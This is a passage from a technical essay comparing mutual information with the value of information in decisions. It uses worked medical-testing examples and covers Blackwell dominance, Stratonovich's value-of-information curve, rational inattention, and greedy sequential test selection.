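and the first is only ε/(2q) times the second. If q = 0.2 and ε = 0.004, the test for X has 1 bit against 0.722 for W but captures 1% of the value. Choosing a smaller ε makes this share as small as one likes.

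Choosing test C over the test that detects one ill patient in 20 gave up all the available value because C never changes the treatment. Both of Tuisov's tests, by contrast, are perfectly accurate and change what the decision-maker names, so the loss comes from the stakes alone. If ε were zero, X would not affect which action is best, and the test for X would have no MI about a target that left X out. With any positive ε, however small, the test has a full bit of MI, because the choice of target can reflect whether X affects the best action but not how much is at stake.

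A decision-maker could build the stakes into the target and the scoring rule, but this requires the utilities, and anyone who has those can compute the VoI directly. When losses are bounded, a test with very little MI cannot have much value, which limits how far MI and VoI can disagree in one direction.

### Tests that every decision-maker ranks the same way

Some pairs of tests rank the same way whatever the stakes. Suppose a clerk copies out the results of test A but writes "negative" for a random third of the positives. A doctor who sees only the copy has a test with a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 87%, an MI of 0.125 bits and a VoI of 6.33 at the original threshold. No doctor should prefer the copy, because a doctor with the original results could reproduce it by rolling a die after each positive, and choosing the best action after each original result does at least as well as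 acting on the die.

In general, test X dominates test Y if someone could produce Y's result by adding noise to X's result. The noise may depend on X's result but not on the hidden variable. By the argument about the clerk, every decision-maker then does at least as well with X as with Y. The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse in the early 1950s: if every decision-maker does at least as well with X, whatever their actions and utilities, then X dominates Y.

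*On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) gives an equivalent condition based on posteriors. Test X dominates test Y exactly when the average of every convex function of the posterior is at least as high with X as with Y. This covers every decision problem because V, the highest expected utility at each belief, is convex. Checking the condition at one prior that gives every state a positive probability is enough, because it then holds for every prior. MI is the VoI under the log score, so it also ranks a dominating test at least as high as the test it dominates.

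A higher MI does not imply dominance, as tests A and B show. No recipe can produce B from A, because both of A's results occur among well patients. Any recipe that sometimes gives "positive" would therefore do so for some well patients, which B never does. No recipe can produce A from B either. All well patients test negative on B, so the recipe would have to change 20% of B's negatives to positives to match A's false alarms. Half of the ill patients also test negative on B, and a fifth of their results would change to positive. Adding the half who already test positive gives 60% of ill patients, compared with 90% on A.

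With two states, one test dominates another if it is worth at least as much at every threshold. A has more than three times the MI of C but does not dominate it. At thresholds below about 0.043, a doctor would rather have C, because a negative result on C rules out the illness. C does not dominate A, and neither B nor C dominates the other, so Blackwell's criterion ranks none of the three pairs.

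Ginebra uses dominance to define what counts as a measure of the information in a test. A valid measure must satisfy three requirements.

- It gives a single real number.
- It gives zero to a test whose result is independent of the state.
- It never ranks a test below one that it dominates.

MI and VoI both meet the requirements, as does any sum of the two with positive weights. The requirements exclude some plausible scores, such as one that penalizes the average randomness of the result once the state is known. Attaching an irrelevant coin toss to the report of test A would worsen that score without changing how informative the report is.

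If neither of two tests dominates the other, valid measures can rank them in either order. Ginebra does not add further requirements to the definition, because the obvious ones exclude measures that people have good reasons to use. One possible requirement is that if a coin decides whether the doctor runs test A or B, the information is the average of the information from each. Ginebra notes that the measures satisfying this are the averages of convex functions of the posterior. For a given prior, each of these is the VoI in some decision. A doctor who uses such a measure to choose between A and B is therefore choosing a decision problem, even if nobody has written it down.

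Dominance does not account for the cost of tests. It also excludes problems in which the observation itself is the payoff, such as trying a drug on a patient who benefits if it works.

### The same tests in different decisions

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves that every test is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel decision, with the two payoffs added. The proof shows that every test is worth at least as much in the first problem if and only if the first problem's V minus the second's is convex, and that any such convex difference is the V of some further decision problem.

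For example, suppose the doctor must also decide whether to isolate the patient, where isolating an ill patient is worth +50 and isolating a well one is worth -50. The value of each test is now the sum of its values in the two decisions. Test A is worth 9.5 + 1 = 10.5 and test B is worth 7.5 + 5 = 12.5, so B is now the better test.

Adding a new option to the same decision has no such guaranteed effect. Suppose the doctor could also give a harmless drug worth +70 to an ill patient and 0 to a well one. Giving it to everyone has an expected utility of 14. The harmless drug is the best choice whether the result on A is positive or negative, so the VoI of A falls from 9.5 to zero.

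Even two scores based on utility can rank information differently. One is the rise in expected utility from having the information for free, and the other is the highest price the decision-maker would pay for it. Abbas and Hazen show in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* (2025) that the two scores are guaranteed to give the same ranking within one decision problem only if utility is linear or exponential in money.

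An investor with $100 and logarithmic utility can make one of two bets. The first pays $20 if the investor calls a fair coin correctly. The second pays $44.50 if a venture succeeds, and the chance of that is 50%. Losing either bet would cost the investor everything, so without information the investor makes neither.

| Information about | Wealth afterwards, if the information is free | Certain wealth with the same expected utility | Highest price the investor would pay |
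|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | $120 | $120.00 | $20.00 |
| The venture | $144.50 or $100 | $120.21 | $19.80 |

When both are free, the venture information gives higher expected utility than the coin information, but the investor would pay more for the coin information. Paying makes the investor poorer, and a poorer investor with this utility function minds the uneven outcome more. The two scores agree for the doctor because the cost of a test is already in units of utility.

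Abbas and Hazen find that when a firm compares information across departments that share a utility function, the two scores agree only if the function is linear. They advise against using the rise in expected utility for such comparisons when attitudes to risk matter.

### When free information does harm

MI is never negative, and neither is VoI when the conditions of Good's theorem hold. VoI can be negative if other people react to the information or a rule limits what the agent may do.

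Suppose two farmers have fields beside the same river. One of the fields will flood this year, and each is equally likely to. The dry field will yield 100 sacks and the flooded one none, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they get. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If they agree in advance to share the harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 sacks, with a utility of 7.07, so both agree.

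If a forecaster announces which field will flood before the farmers sign, the farmer with the dry field refuses to sign. The forecast provides one bit of information about the flood, but it lowers each farmer's expected utility, calculated before the announcement, by 2.07, back to 5.

A forecast given to only one of the farmers does the same harm if the other knows about it. The informed farmer would want to share only if their own field were going to flood, so the other farmer turns down any offer. The informed farmer's expected utility is then 5, lower than with no forecast. If the forecast were secret, the informed farmer could share only when their own field was going to flood, and their expected utility would be 8.54. Good's theorem does not apply when the other farmer knows about the forecast, because that changes what the other farmer does and therefore what each of the informed farmer's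 actions is worth.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) illustrates this difference between private and public news with an example. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year in one state of the world, with probability 0.6, or 80 in the other. People can trade claims to next year's corn. Someone who privately learns the coming state can sell their claims to corn in the other state, which raises their expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210. If everybody learns it, prices adjust immediately, each person ends up with the same corn as before, and expected utility remains 9.537. People would therefore spend real resources on news that has no value to the community as a whole.

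Public news has value in Hirshleifer's model if people can also produce. When each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 units for only one of the two states, public news lets everyone invest for the state that will occur. Unlike the farmers, whose insurance the early forecast destroys, the people in this model are identical and so have nothing to insure with each other.

Pozzi, Malings and Minca, in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, mention a similar case from business, where information is useless to one entrepreneur but helps a competitor take part of the market. They mainly study an agent who must follow an outside rule that depends on a probability, such as a building code that requires repairs when the probability of failure is too high.

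Suppose the hospital has such a rule and requires treatment whenever the probability of illness is at least 0.22, although the doctor's own threshold is 0.25. At the prior of 0.2, the doctor is free not to treat. A positive result on test C raises the probability to 0.2475, and the doctor has to treat, at an expected loss. The VoI of C is then 0.2 × 75 - 0.608 × 25 = -0.2, so the doctor would rather not have the result, even for free. If the rule's threshold is 0.2 instead, the doctor has to treat without a test, with an expected utility of -5, and a negative result on any of the tests would allow the doctor not to treat.

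| Hospital rule | VoI of A | VoI of B | VoI of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Must treat at 0.22 or above | 9.5 | 7.5 | -0.2 |
| Must treat at 0.2 or above | 14.5 | 12.5 | 4.8 |

The MI of each test is the same in all three rows. The rule makes the doctor's expected utility drop suddenly at the required probability. The curve is therefore no longer convex, and its average over the posteriors can be lower than its value at the prior. Pozzi and colleagues prove that under such a rule, a test that barely changes the belief can have a large positive or negative value. A perfect test is worth at least as much with the rule as without it, provided the rule never requires the wrong action once the state is certain.

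*Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) calculates the effect for the owner of a component that deteriorates over time. A repair costs half as much as a failure for the owner, but only a quarter as much for society. Society does best if the component is repaired once the probability of damage exceeds 35%, while an owner free to choose would wait until about 60%. Just below 35%, a free but noisy inspection has a negative value for the owner, about 8% of the cost of a failure. Just above 35%, the owner overvalues the same inspection, because a good result would remove the obligation to repair.

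Measured by society's costs, the inspection never has a negative value, because the rule is the best one for society. The regulator would therefore want some inspections that the owner prefers to avoid. Li and Pozzi find that the owner has less reason to avoid inspections if the rule takes inspections into account. When the same noisy inspection is available at every step, the best threshold for society rises to 44%, closer to the owner's own.

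## How much utility can a given number of bits buy?

A test can have mutual information and no value, as test C does at the original threshold, but it cannot have value without mutual information. If the result is independent of everything that affects the doctor's utility, the posterior equals the prior whatever the result, so the same action stays best and the VoI is zero. Independence from the best action alone does not guarantee zero VoI. In the example of drugs X and Y, the colour of the result has no MI with the best drug but one bit with the patient's condition, and the test's VoI is 24.75.

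When losses are bounded, even a test with some MI can be worth only so much.

### A limit for any decision with bounded losses

Tuisov proves the limit for losses between 0 and some maximum Lmax. With MI in nats,

VoI ≤ Lmax × √(MI / 2)

The proof starts with the total variation distance between two beliefs, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. With two states, it is the change in the probability of illness. If the doctor takes the action that is best under one belief and uses it under another, its expected loss rises by at most Lmax times the distance between the two beliefs. The best action under the second belief does at least as well, so the lowest achievable expected loss changes by at most Lmax times the distance between prior and posterior.

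Pinsker's inequality then implies that the distance is at most √(KL / 2), where KL is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior in nats. The average KL divergence is the MI, and the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the average distance is at most √(MI / 2).

For the doctor, Lmax is 75, the loss from leaving an ill patient untreated. The steps give these figures for test A:

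| Quantity | Test A |
|---|---|
| VoI | 9.5 |
| 75 × average distance | 16.8 |
| 75 × average of √(KL / 2) | 21.9 |
| 75 × √(MI / 2) | 22.2 |

The limit of 22.2 doesn't help this doctor, because even perfect information is worth only 15. The limit is below 15 only for tests that provide less than 0.115 bits. Adding 25 to the loss of both actions for well patients doesn't change any test's VoI, but each action's loss then differs by only 50 between the two states. The first step of the proof depends only on this difference, so 50 can replace 75, and the limit for test A becomes 14.8.

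The square root is necessary. For the smooth losses that Painsky and Wornell studied, VoI was at most a constant times MI, but no such constant exists for the treatment decision. Suppose a patient's prior is 0.25, where treating and not treating have equal expected utility. A test that moves the belief to 0.30 or 0.20 with equal probability provides 0.0097 bits of MI and is worth 2.5. A test that moves it to 0.26 or 0.24 provides about 0.0004 bits and is worth 0.5. The second test has a twenty-fifth of the MI but a fifth of the value.

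### The best test for each number of bits

A sharper limit comes from asking, for one particular decision, what the best possible test with a given MI is worth. Ruslan Stratonovich, a Soviet physicist, posed this problem in 1965 and developed the theory with Grishanin, according to Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*. Stratonovich used the name "value of information" for the answer, which is a curve:

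U(I) = highest expected utility with any test whose MI is at most I

V(I) = U(I) - U(0)

Each test has its own VoI, and V(I) is the ceiling on the VoI of all tests with I bits or fewer.

Shannon had already studied a closely related problem about messages. His rate-distortion function (defined in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, 2021) gives the fewest bits that can convey a source with an average error no greater than a chosen level. Stratonovich's curve inverts this function to give the smallest average error possible with a given number of bits, where the error is the doctor's opportunity loss.

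Merging two test results that lead to the same action leaves the utility unchanged and cannot raise the MI. To find the best test, we therefore only need to consider tests that report a recommended action, "treat" or "do not treat". Kamatsuka, Yoshida and Matsushima (2022), in *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information*, prove that such tests reach the limit.

What remains is to choose the probability of each recommendation a in each state s. Put a price of λ units of utility on each bit and maximise expected utility minus λ × MI. For one state, the terms to maximise are

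sum over a of P(a given s) × [u(a, s) - λ log2( P(a given s) / P(a) )]

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one recommendation to another gains nothing, so the square bracket must have the same value for every recommendation in use. (P(a) shifts slightly too, but MI is the average KL divergence from P(a), and P(a) is the set of default probabilities that makes this average smallest, so a slight shift has no first-order effect.) Writing the common value as λ log2 Z(s) and solving gives

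P(a given s) = P(a) × 2^(u(a, s)/λ) / Z(s)

This is the same exponential form as the earlier one for the agent with a KL penalty, except that the default probabilities are now the averages of the rule's own probabilities.

The formula for the rule contains P(a), which itself depends on the rule, so a computer has to find both together. *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) gives a method that repeatedly computes each from the other. At a price of 25 per bit, for example, the doctor might start by guessing that the test recommends treatment half the time. The formula then gives a rule that recommends it 44% of the time, the next round gives 40%, and the share eventually settles at 28.6%.

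### The curve for the treatment decision

With two actions, the doctor can solve the problem by hand. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after recommendation a is P(s) × 2^(u(a, s)/λ) / Z(s). Dividing the posterior after "treat" by the posterior after "do not treat" cancels P(s) and Z(s). With x = 2^(25/λ), the ratio is x³ for illness, because treating an ill patient is worth 75, and 1/x for health, because treating a well patient is worth -25.

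Let p be the probability of illness after "do not treat". After "treat", the probabilities of illness and health are x³p and (1 - p)/x, and they must add up to 1. So

p = (x - 1) / (x⁴ - 1) = 1 / ((x + 1)(x² + 1))

At x = 3, for example, the best test leaves the probability of illness at 0.025 or 0.675. For a patient with a prior of 0.2, the test result is "treat" 26.9% of the time, since the posteriors must average to 0.2. The MI is 0.354 bits and the VoI is 0.269 × 42.5 = 11.44.

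| x | Price per bit | P(ill) after "do not treat" | P(ill) after "treat" | MI in bits | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 123 | 0.200 | 0.305 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 42.7 | 0.123 | 0.415 | 0.068 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.067 | 0.533 | 0.185 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 0.025 | 0.675 | 0.354 | 11.44 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.610 | 14.39 |

As x grows without limit, the test becomes perfect, with 0.722 bits and a VoI of 15.

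A test with Test A's mutual information (MI) of 0.2535 bits could be worth at most about 9.64. A is worth 9.5, so it is close to ideal for this decision. The best test with the same MI would have a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 86%, compared with A's 90% and 80%. A test with Test B's 0.269 bits could be worth up to about 9.95, but B is worth only 7.5. With the harsher treatment, A is worth 1 out of a possible 5.01, and B is worth 5 out of a possible 5.25.

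The two posteriors depend on the price and the utilities but not on the prior, which determines only how often each recommendation occurs. At a price of 15.8 per bit, a doctor should buy information about any patient with a prior between 0.025 and 0.675 and act on the prior for everyone else.

### What one more bit is worth

The price λ is also the slope of the curve. At the best point for a given λ, slightly more information raises utility at a rate of λ per bit. A doctor who already has the best test with 0.354 bits would gain utility at a rate of 15.8 per extra bit, and a doctor with no test would gain it at a rate of 123. Belavkin (2024), in *Data, Information and its Value*, gives the same rule in nats and calls the slope a temperature, since the exponential form also appears in physics.

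The curve is concave. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two tests gives the average of their MI and the average of their VoI, so the best test with that average MI has a VoI of at least that average.

A limit of 0.354 bits per patient makes sense as an average over many patients. Suppose a colleague knows the diagnoses of 1,000 patients and can send the doctor 354 binary digits in total. If the colleague encodes the diagnoses together, the doctor can achieve close to 11.44 per patient. Stratonovich also considered limits on the number of distinct messages, and Belavkin's 2014 paper reports Stratonovich's theorem that the different limits give the same value in the long run.

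For a decision-maker who estimates a normally distributed quantity with squared-error loss, one more bit halves the typical error. Belavkin applies this rule to forecasts of bitcoin's daily returns. A forecast that explains 5% of the variance needs only 0.037 bits, but how good it is depends on how much information the data contain. Belavkin estimates the MI between past prices and the next return, then compares the errors of linear regression and neural networks with the smallest error that this MI allows. The estimate uses a formula for normal distributions that can understate the true MI, so a nonlinear model might do better than this limit.

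The same curve also helps people who want to reveal little. Kamatsuka and colleagues consider an owner of private records who publishes a blurred version of them. The owner wants a legitimate user to gain as much as possible while the MI between the records and the published version stays below a set level. If the owner knows what decision the user faces, the owner can achieve this by publishing the action that the best rule recommends.

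### Mutual information as a cost

In economics, the theory of rational inattention treats MI as the price a decision-maker pays and not as the good being bought. Christopher Sims proposed it in 2003. People have access to more information than they can absorb, so, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023), in *Rational Inattention*, put it, what they act on depends on what they choose to pay attention to. Sims limited the MI between the state and the person's choice. Many later models charge for it instead, as in the lecture slides of Stevens (2022), where the person maximises

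expected utility - θ × MI

This is the problem solved above, with θ as the price. *Rational Inattention* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) describes the two versions as a fixed budget of bits and a fixed price per bit, which give points on the same curve.

Suppose the doctor has a thick file on each patient that would settle the diagnosis if read closely, and each bit of attention reduces the doctor's utility by 25. The doctor then absorbs 0.185 bits, which reduces utility by 4.62 but raises it by 8.10 through better decisions. The doctor looks careless, treating 76% of the ill patients and 17% of the well ones even though the file always contains the answer. If each bit reduced utility by more than 123, the doctor would leave the file closed and treat nobody. These choice probabilities follow a version of the logit model, which economists commonly use to describe how consumers choose between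 products.

When each bit of MI reduces a test's net value, higher MI counts against the test. If the reduction is 25 per bit, test A has a net value of 9.5 - 6.34 = 3.16 and test B has a net value of 7.5 - 6.72 = 0.78, but a doctor who maximised MI would choose B.

Polson and Zantedeschi observe that the usual model assumes the cost of attention is λ × MI without explaining why, and they try to derive this cost from the log score. But a person who values predictions by the log score gains from MI, so their argument adds λ × MI to the objective, while the model subtracts it. Using MI as the cost of attention therefore needs a different justification.

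Engineers use the same penalty for machines with limited capacity. Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* weighs the bits an agent needs to specify a sequence of future decisions against its future reward. In *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes*, Sledge, Emigh and Príncipe (2018) limit the MI between a game-playing program's situation and its move. A tight limit makes the program respond similarly to similar situations, which leaves fewer cases to explore.

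### Can the first bit be worth nothing?

Stratonovich's curve is steepest at the start, which appears to contradict a well-known result in economics. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz (1984) gave conditions under which the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Chade and Schlee explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000) that, under these conditions, useful information must have increasing returns over some range, since its value starts out flat and has to rise later.

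The doctor's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory sells a test that is correct with probability r for both ill and well patients, and charges more for a higher r. At r = 0.5 the test is no better than a coin toss. Until r reaches 4/7, or about 57%, a positive result leaves the probability of illness below 0.25, so the doctor treats nobody. Above that, the VoI is 35r - 20. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 57% therefore adds nothing to the VoI, while raising it by the same amount again adds 2.5.

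The original theorem assumes that the decision-maker's best action can vary smoothly as the information becomes uninformative, rather than relying on a gap of this kind. *Another look at the Radner--Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2003) examines this assumption. It holds, for example, when the decision-maker estimates the state under squared-error loss. The best estimate then moves in proportion to r - 0.5 when the accuracy r is near 0.5, and the VoI grows with the square of that movement, so the first small improvement in accuracy has almost no value.

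But the MI of the laboratory's test also grows with the square of r - 0.5, so the same VoI rises in proportion to the number of bits. Radner and Stiglitz knew that their result "depends, of course, on the way the quantity of information is measured" (quoted in Whitmeyer, 2024, *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*). *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the tests alone that makes the first increment worthless to every decision-maker. When a family of tests fails the condition, the first increment has value for someone. For example, a doctor whose threshold is exactly 0.2 gains from the laboratory's test as soon as r exceeds 0.5.

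For the original doctor, though, the flat stretch remains when information is measured in bits. At 57% accuracy, the laboratory's test provides 0.0095 bits and is still worthless. Radner and Stiglitz's result still differs from Stratonovich's because they follow one family of tests as it improves, while he picks the best test of any kind for each number of bits. With 0.0095 bits, the best test is positive for one patient in eight, raises the probability of illness to 0.33 for those patients, and is worth about 0.97. Even a crude alternative, giving a perfect test to 13 randomly chosen patients in every 1,000, uses about the same MI per patient and gains 0.20 on average.

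Whitmeyer generalises this mixing argument to any measure of information that, like MI, is an expected divergence of the posterior from the prior and is strictly convex in the posterior. If the decision-maker gets the best test of each amount, the value of information is concave, and the first small amount has a strictly positive marginal value whenever at least two actions are worth considering. If the decision-maker gets the worst test of each amount and there are finitely many actions, the value is almost never concave, and for almost every prior the first small amount is worth nothing.

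The worst tests for the doctor leave the probability of illness at 0, 0.25 or 1, so that as much of the information as possible has no effect on the decision. A test can provide up to 0.073 bits and still be worthless, and test C comes close to this maximum with 0.070 bits. Beyond 0.073 bits, the lowest possible VoI rises by 23.1 per bit.

| Test | MI in bits | Lowest VoI for that MI | Actual VoI | Highest VoI for that MI |
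|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2535 | 4.17 | 9.5 | 9.64 |
| B | 0.269 | 4.53 | 7.5 | 9.95 |
| C | 0.070 | 0 | 0 | 4.43 |

The ranges for A and B overlap almost completely, so a doctor who knew only the MI of the two tests would have little reason to prefer either.

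## What happens when tests are chosen one after another?

A doctor who can order several tests has to decide after each result whether to act or order another test, and which test to order. A testing policy fixes these choices in advance for every possible series of results. For example, one policy is to run test A, stop without treating if the result is negative, and repeat the test if it is positive, treating only if the second result is also positive. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the final action minus the expected cost of the tests.

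Let W(p) be the highest value that any policy can reach from the belief p, and let V(p), as before, be the expected utility of the best action at p. Then

W(p) = max( V(p), max over tests t of [ average of W(posterior after t) - cost of t ] )

Tuisov derives the same equation for algorithms whose computing time has a cost. The doctor should stop testing exactly when no test's bracket is higher than V(p). One-step VoI replaces the W inside the bracket with V, as if the doctor had to act right after the next result. Tuisov also notes that ranking tests by value divided by cost is a useful heuristic but not optimal in general. For example, a test worth 1 at a cost of 0.1 has a higher ratio than a test worth 9.5 at a cost of 3, but if the doctor has time for only one, the first gains 0.9 after its cost and the second gains 6.5.

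### Why the best policy is hard to find

With tests A, B and C, there are 49 policies that use at most two tests, 7,204 that use at most three, and about 156 million that use at most four. The equation avoids most of the work of comparing them, because two series of results that lead to the same belief need only one calculation. If the doctor repeats the same few tests, the belief depends only on the number of positives and negatives on each one. But with many different tests, nearly every combination of results can lead to a different belief, and 30 yes-or-no tests have more than a billion combinations.

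*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2009) shows that efficient methods exist for chains, which are series of variables where each depends directly only on its neighbours, such as the temperature of a room from hour to hour. Suppose a battery-powered sensor can take only a few readings a day. Once it has read the temperature at noon, the morning readings add no information about the afternoon, so a planner can score the hours on either side of noon separately. The method finds the best plans for short stretches and combines them into plans for longer ones. To pick the best 12 of 24 hours, it needs roughly 28,000 calculations, although there are 2.7 million possible choices. A longer version finds the best policy, in which each reading can determine when to take the next.

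The method does not extend far beyond chains. With two sensors whose readings are correlated, choosing the best readings is NP^PP-complete, a class believed to be much harder than NP. The problem is also hard in general for the doctor's model, which has one illness and several tests whose errors are independent. Krause and Guestrin prove that just computing the VoI of a set of such tests is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. No efficient method can estimate this VoI to within any fixed factor unless P = NP, although random sampling can estimate it to within a small absolute error.

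Most people therefore choose greedily, picking the test that scores best for the next step alone. Krause and Guestrin compared greedy choice with the best choice on real data. In room temperature data, the best set of readings reduced uncertainty by several percent more than the greedy set when the sensor could take fewer than about half of the 24 readings. The two sets were almost identical when it could take many. When a program looking for the edges of certain regions of DNA could ask an expert about six positions, the best choice led to 25% fewer classification errors than the greedy one.

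### A test that is worth nothing the first time

Choosing tests greedily by one-step VoI can lose much more than that. Test C is positive for every ill patient and for 76% of well ones. Running it once is worth 0 because a positive result is not quite enough to justify treatment, so a doctor who follows the rule stops at once.

Suppose the doctor can run C twice, with independent errors. The 20% of patients who are ill test positive both times, and so do 46.2% who are well. Two positives lift the probability of illness to 0.302, which justifies treatment, and

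VoI = 0.2 × 75 - 0.462 × 25 = 3.45

A negative result on C rules out the illness, so the natural policy is to repeat the test until a patient tests negative and to treat patients who never do. The table shows the value of this policy if each run costs 1.

| Most runs allowed | VoI before costs | Average number of runs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 6.22 | 2.47 | 3.75 |
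| 5 | 9.93 | 3.49 | 6.44 |
| 11 | 14.02 | 5.37 | 8.65 |

The best limit is eleven runs. Once the doctor is ready to treat, another run has a 0.24 chance of sparing a well patient, so it gains 25 × 0.24 × (1 - p) on average. That exceeds the price of 1 as long as p is below 0.833, and the eleventh positive in a row raises p to 0.837. The doctor who stopped at once gave up 8.65, almost as much as test A is worth. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent. Repeating the test does not help if something in a well patient's blood triggers it every time.

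A doctor who chooses by MI avoids this problem. The first run of C provides 0.070 bits and the second adds 0.067 on average, so the doctor runs C and, if the result is positive, runs it again. The best argument for using MI early in a long investigation is that it also counts results that bring the belief closer to the point where the action would change, while one-step VoI is zero for any result that doesn't change the action by itself.

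Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, found a similar pattern in a simulation. A program asked simulated people to choose between pairs of lotteries and used their noisy answers to identify which of four economic theories described each person. Across 1,000 simulated people, picking questions by one-step VoI identified the theory significantly less often than picking them at random, while picking by MI did significantly better than random.

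### Where choosing by bits goes wrong

MI does not show when to stop testing. Suppose the doctor can run test A up to three times, and the first two results are positive, so the probability of illness is 0.835. A third run would provide 0.241 bits, nearly as much as the first run's 0.2535. But even a negative result would leave the probability at 0.388, so the doctor would treat either way and the third run is worth nothing. Similarly, after eleven positives on test C, a twelfth run would provide 0.109 bits, more than the first did, but it is worth only 0.98 and costs 1.

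A doctor could fix this by choosing tests by MI and deciding when to stop by VoI. That would not help with a case that Golovin and colleagues constructed, in which both greedy rules choose the wrong tests from the start. In medical terms, suppose an illness has 1,024 equally likely strains, each of which needs its own drug. Every patient also carries a harmless marker, which is 0 or 1 with equal chances. The strains have numbers written with ten binary digits. The doctor can order three kinds of test, all at the same price:

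- The marker test shows the marker.
- Each of ten digit tests shows whether one digit of the strain's number equals the marker.
- Each of 1,024 strain tests shows whether the patient has one particular strain.

A doctor who runs the marker test and then the ten digit tests knows the strain after 11 tests, but a doctor who chooses greedily never orders any of them. The marker is independent of the strain, and without the marker, both results of a digit test are equally likely whatever the digit is. So each of the 11 tests has zero MI with the strain and zero one-step VoI. A strain test has an MI of 0.011 bits, and it raises the chance of picking the right drug from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024. Both rules therefore choose a strain test. If the answer is no, the doctor faces the same problem with 1,023 strains and chooses another strain test. Finding the strain this way takes about 512 tests on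 average.

Golovin and colleagues prove that the gap grows without limit. With n combinations of strain and marker, greedy choice needs at least n/(4 log2 n) times as many tests as the best policy. The result holds for every rule that scores a test only by how it changes the probabilities of the groups the doctor wants to tell apart, here the strains.

The doctor could instead measure MI with the strain and the marker together. Each of the 11 useful tests then provides one bit, and greedy choice finds them. But the wider target fails in another of their examples. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely conditions, each with its own yes-or-no test. All but the last condition call for the same drug, so the test for the last condition settles the decision at once. All 1,024 tests have the same MI with the condition, so a doctor who chooses by MI may order hundreds of them before the decision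 is settled. Measuring MI with the best drug would have worked here.

### Diminishing returns

The marker test and the digit tests are complementary, which means that they are worth more together than separately. Greedy choice is safe when this can't happen. Consider first a doctor who commits to k tests in advance. If the errors of the tests are independent given the patient's state, then

MI of a test given earlier results = entropy of its result given the earlier results - entropy of its result given the state

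Earlier results can only lower the first term on average, and they do not affect the second. After one run of test A, the first term falls from 0.925 to 0.838 bits and the second stays at 0.671, so the MI falls from 0.2535 to 0.167 bits.

Because of these diminishing returns, greedy choice gets close to the best set. Suppose the best k tests provide M bits together and the doctor has m bits so far. Adding all k of those tests would bring the total to at least M, so the gains from adding each one separately sum to at least M - m, and at least one of them adds (M - m)/k bits or more. Each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to M. After k steps, at most (1 - 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

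*BALAR* (2026) proves a version of this guarantee for a system that decides which question to ask which user. If the answers are independent given the hidden state, greedy choice by MI collects at least 63% as much information as the best fixed set of the same size. A policy that adapts to the answers might collect more than that fixed set. The guarantee applies to bits, so greedy choice may achieve less than 63% of the utility. VoI has no such guarantee even when errors are independent, since the first run of C is worth 0 and the second adds 3.45.

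In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) compare greedy choice with the best adaptive policy, using a stronger condition of the same name. A score is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a test never rises as results come in, whatever those results are. If, in addition, no test is ever expected to lower the score, greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best policy's expected score with the same number of tests.

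Neither of the doctor's scores meets this condition. The MI of test A rises from 0.2535 to 0.398 bits after a positive result, although it falls on average. The one-step VoI of test C rises from 0 to 4.27 after a positive result. Golovin and Krause show that without the condition, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best policy in general, under standard assumptions about computational complexity. In their example, a treasure hunt, certain groups of items jointly encode the location of the treasure.

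Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, define a ratio that measures how far a problem departs from adaptive submodularity, and prove guarantees for greedy choice that depend on this ratio. For noisy linear measurements, *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives conditions under which greedy choice by information gain is exactly optimal, and cases where it is not.

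### Halving the hypotheses

MI does have a strong guarantee when the tests are free of noise and the aim is to identify the hidden state exactly. Each state, or hypothesis, then determines every test result, and each result rules out some hypotheses. The MI of a noise-free test is the entropy of its result, so a doctor who chooses yes-or-no tests by MI picks the one that splits the remaining probability most evenly, as a good player of twenty questions does. This choice also removes the most probability in expectation, and the probability removed is an adaptive submodular score.

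Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan prove in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) that if n hypotheses are equally likely, the greedy policy's average cost is at most 4(1 + ln(n - 1)) times that of the best policy. For 405 hypotheses, the factor is about 28. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of n.

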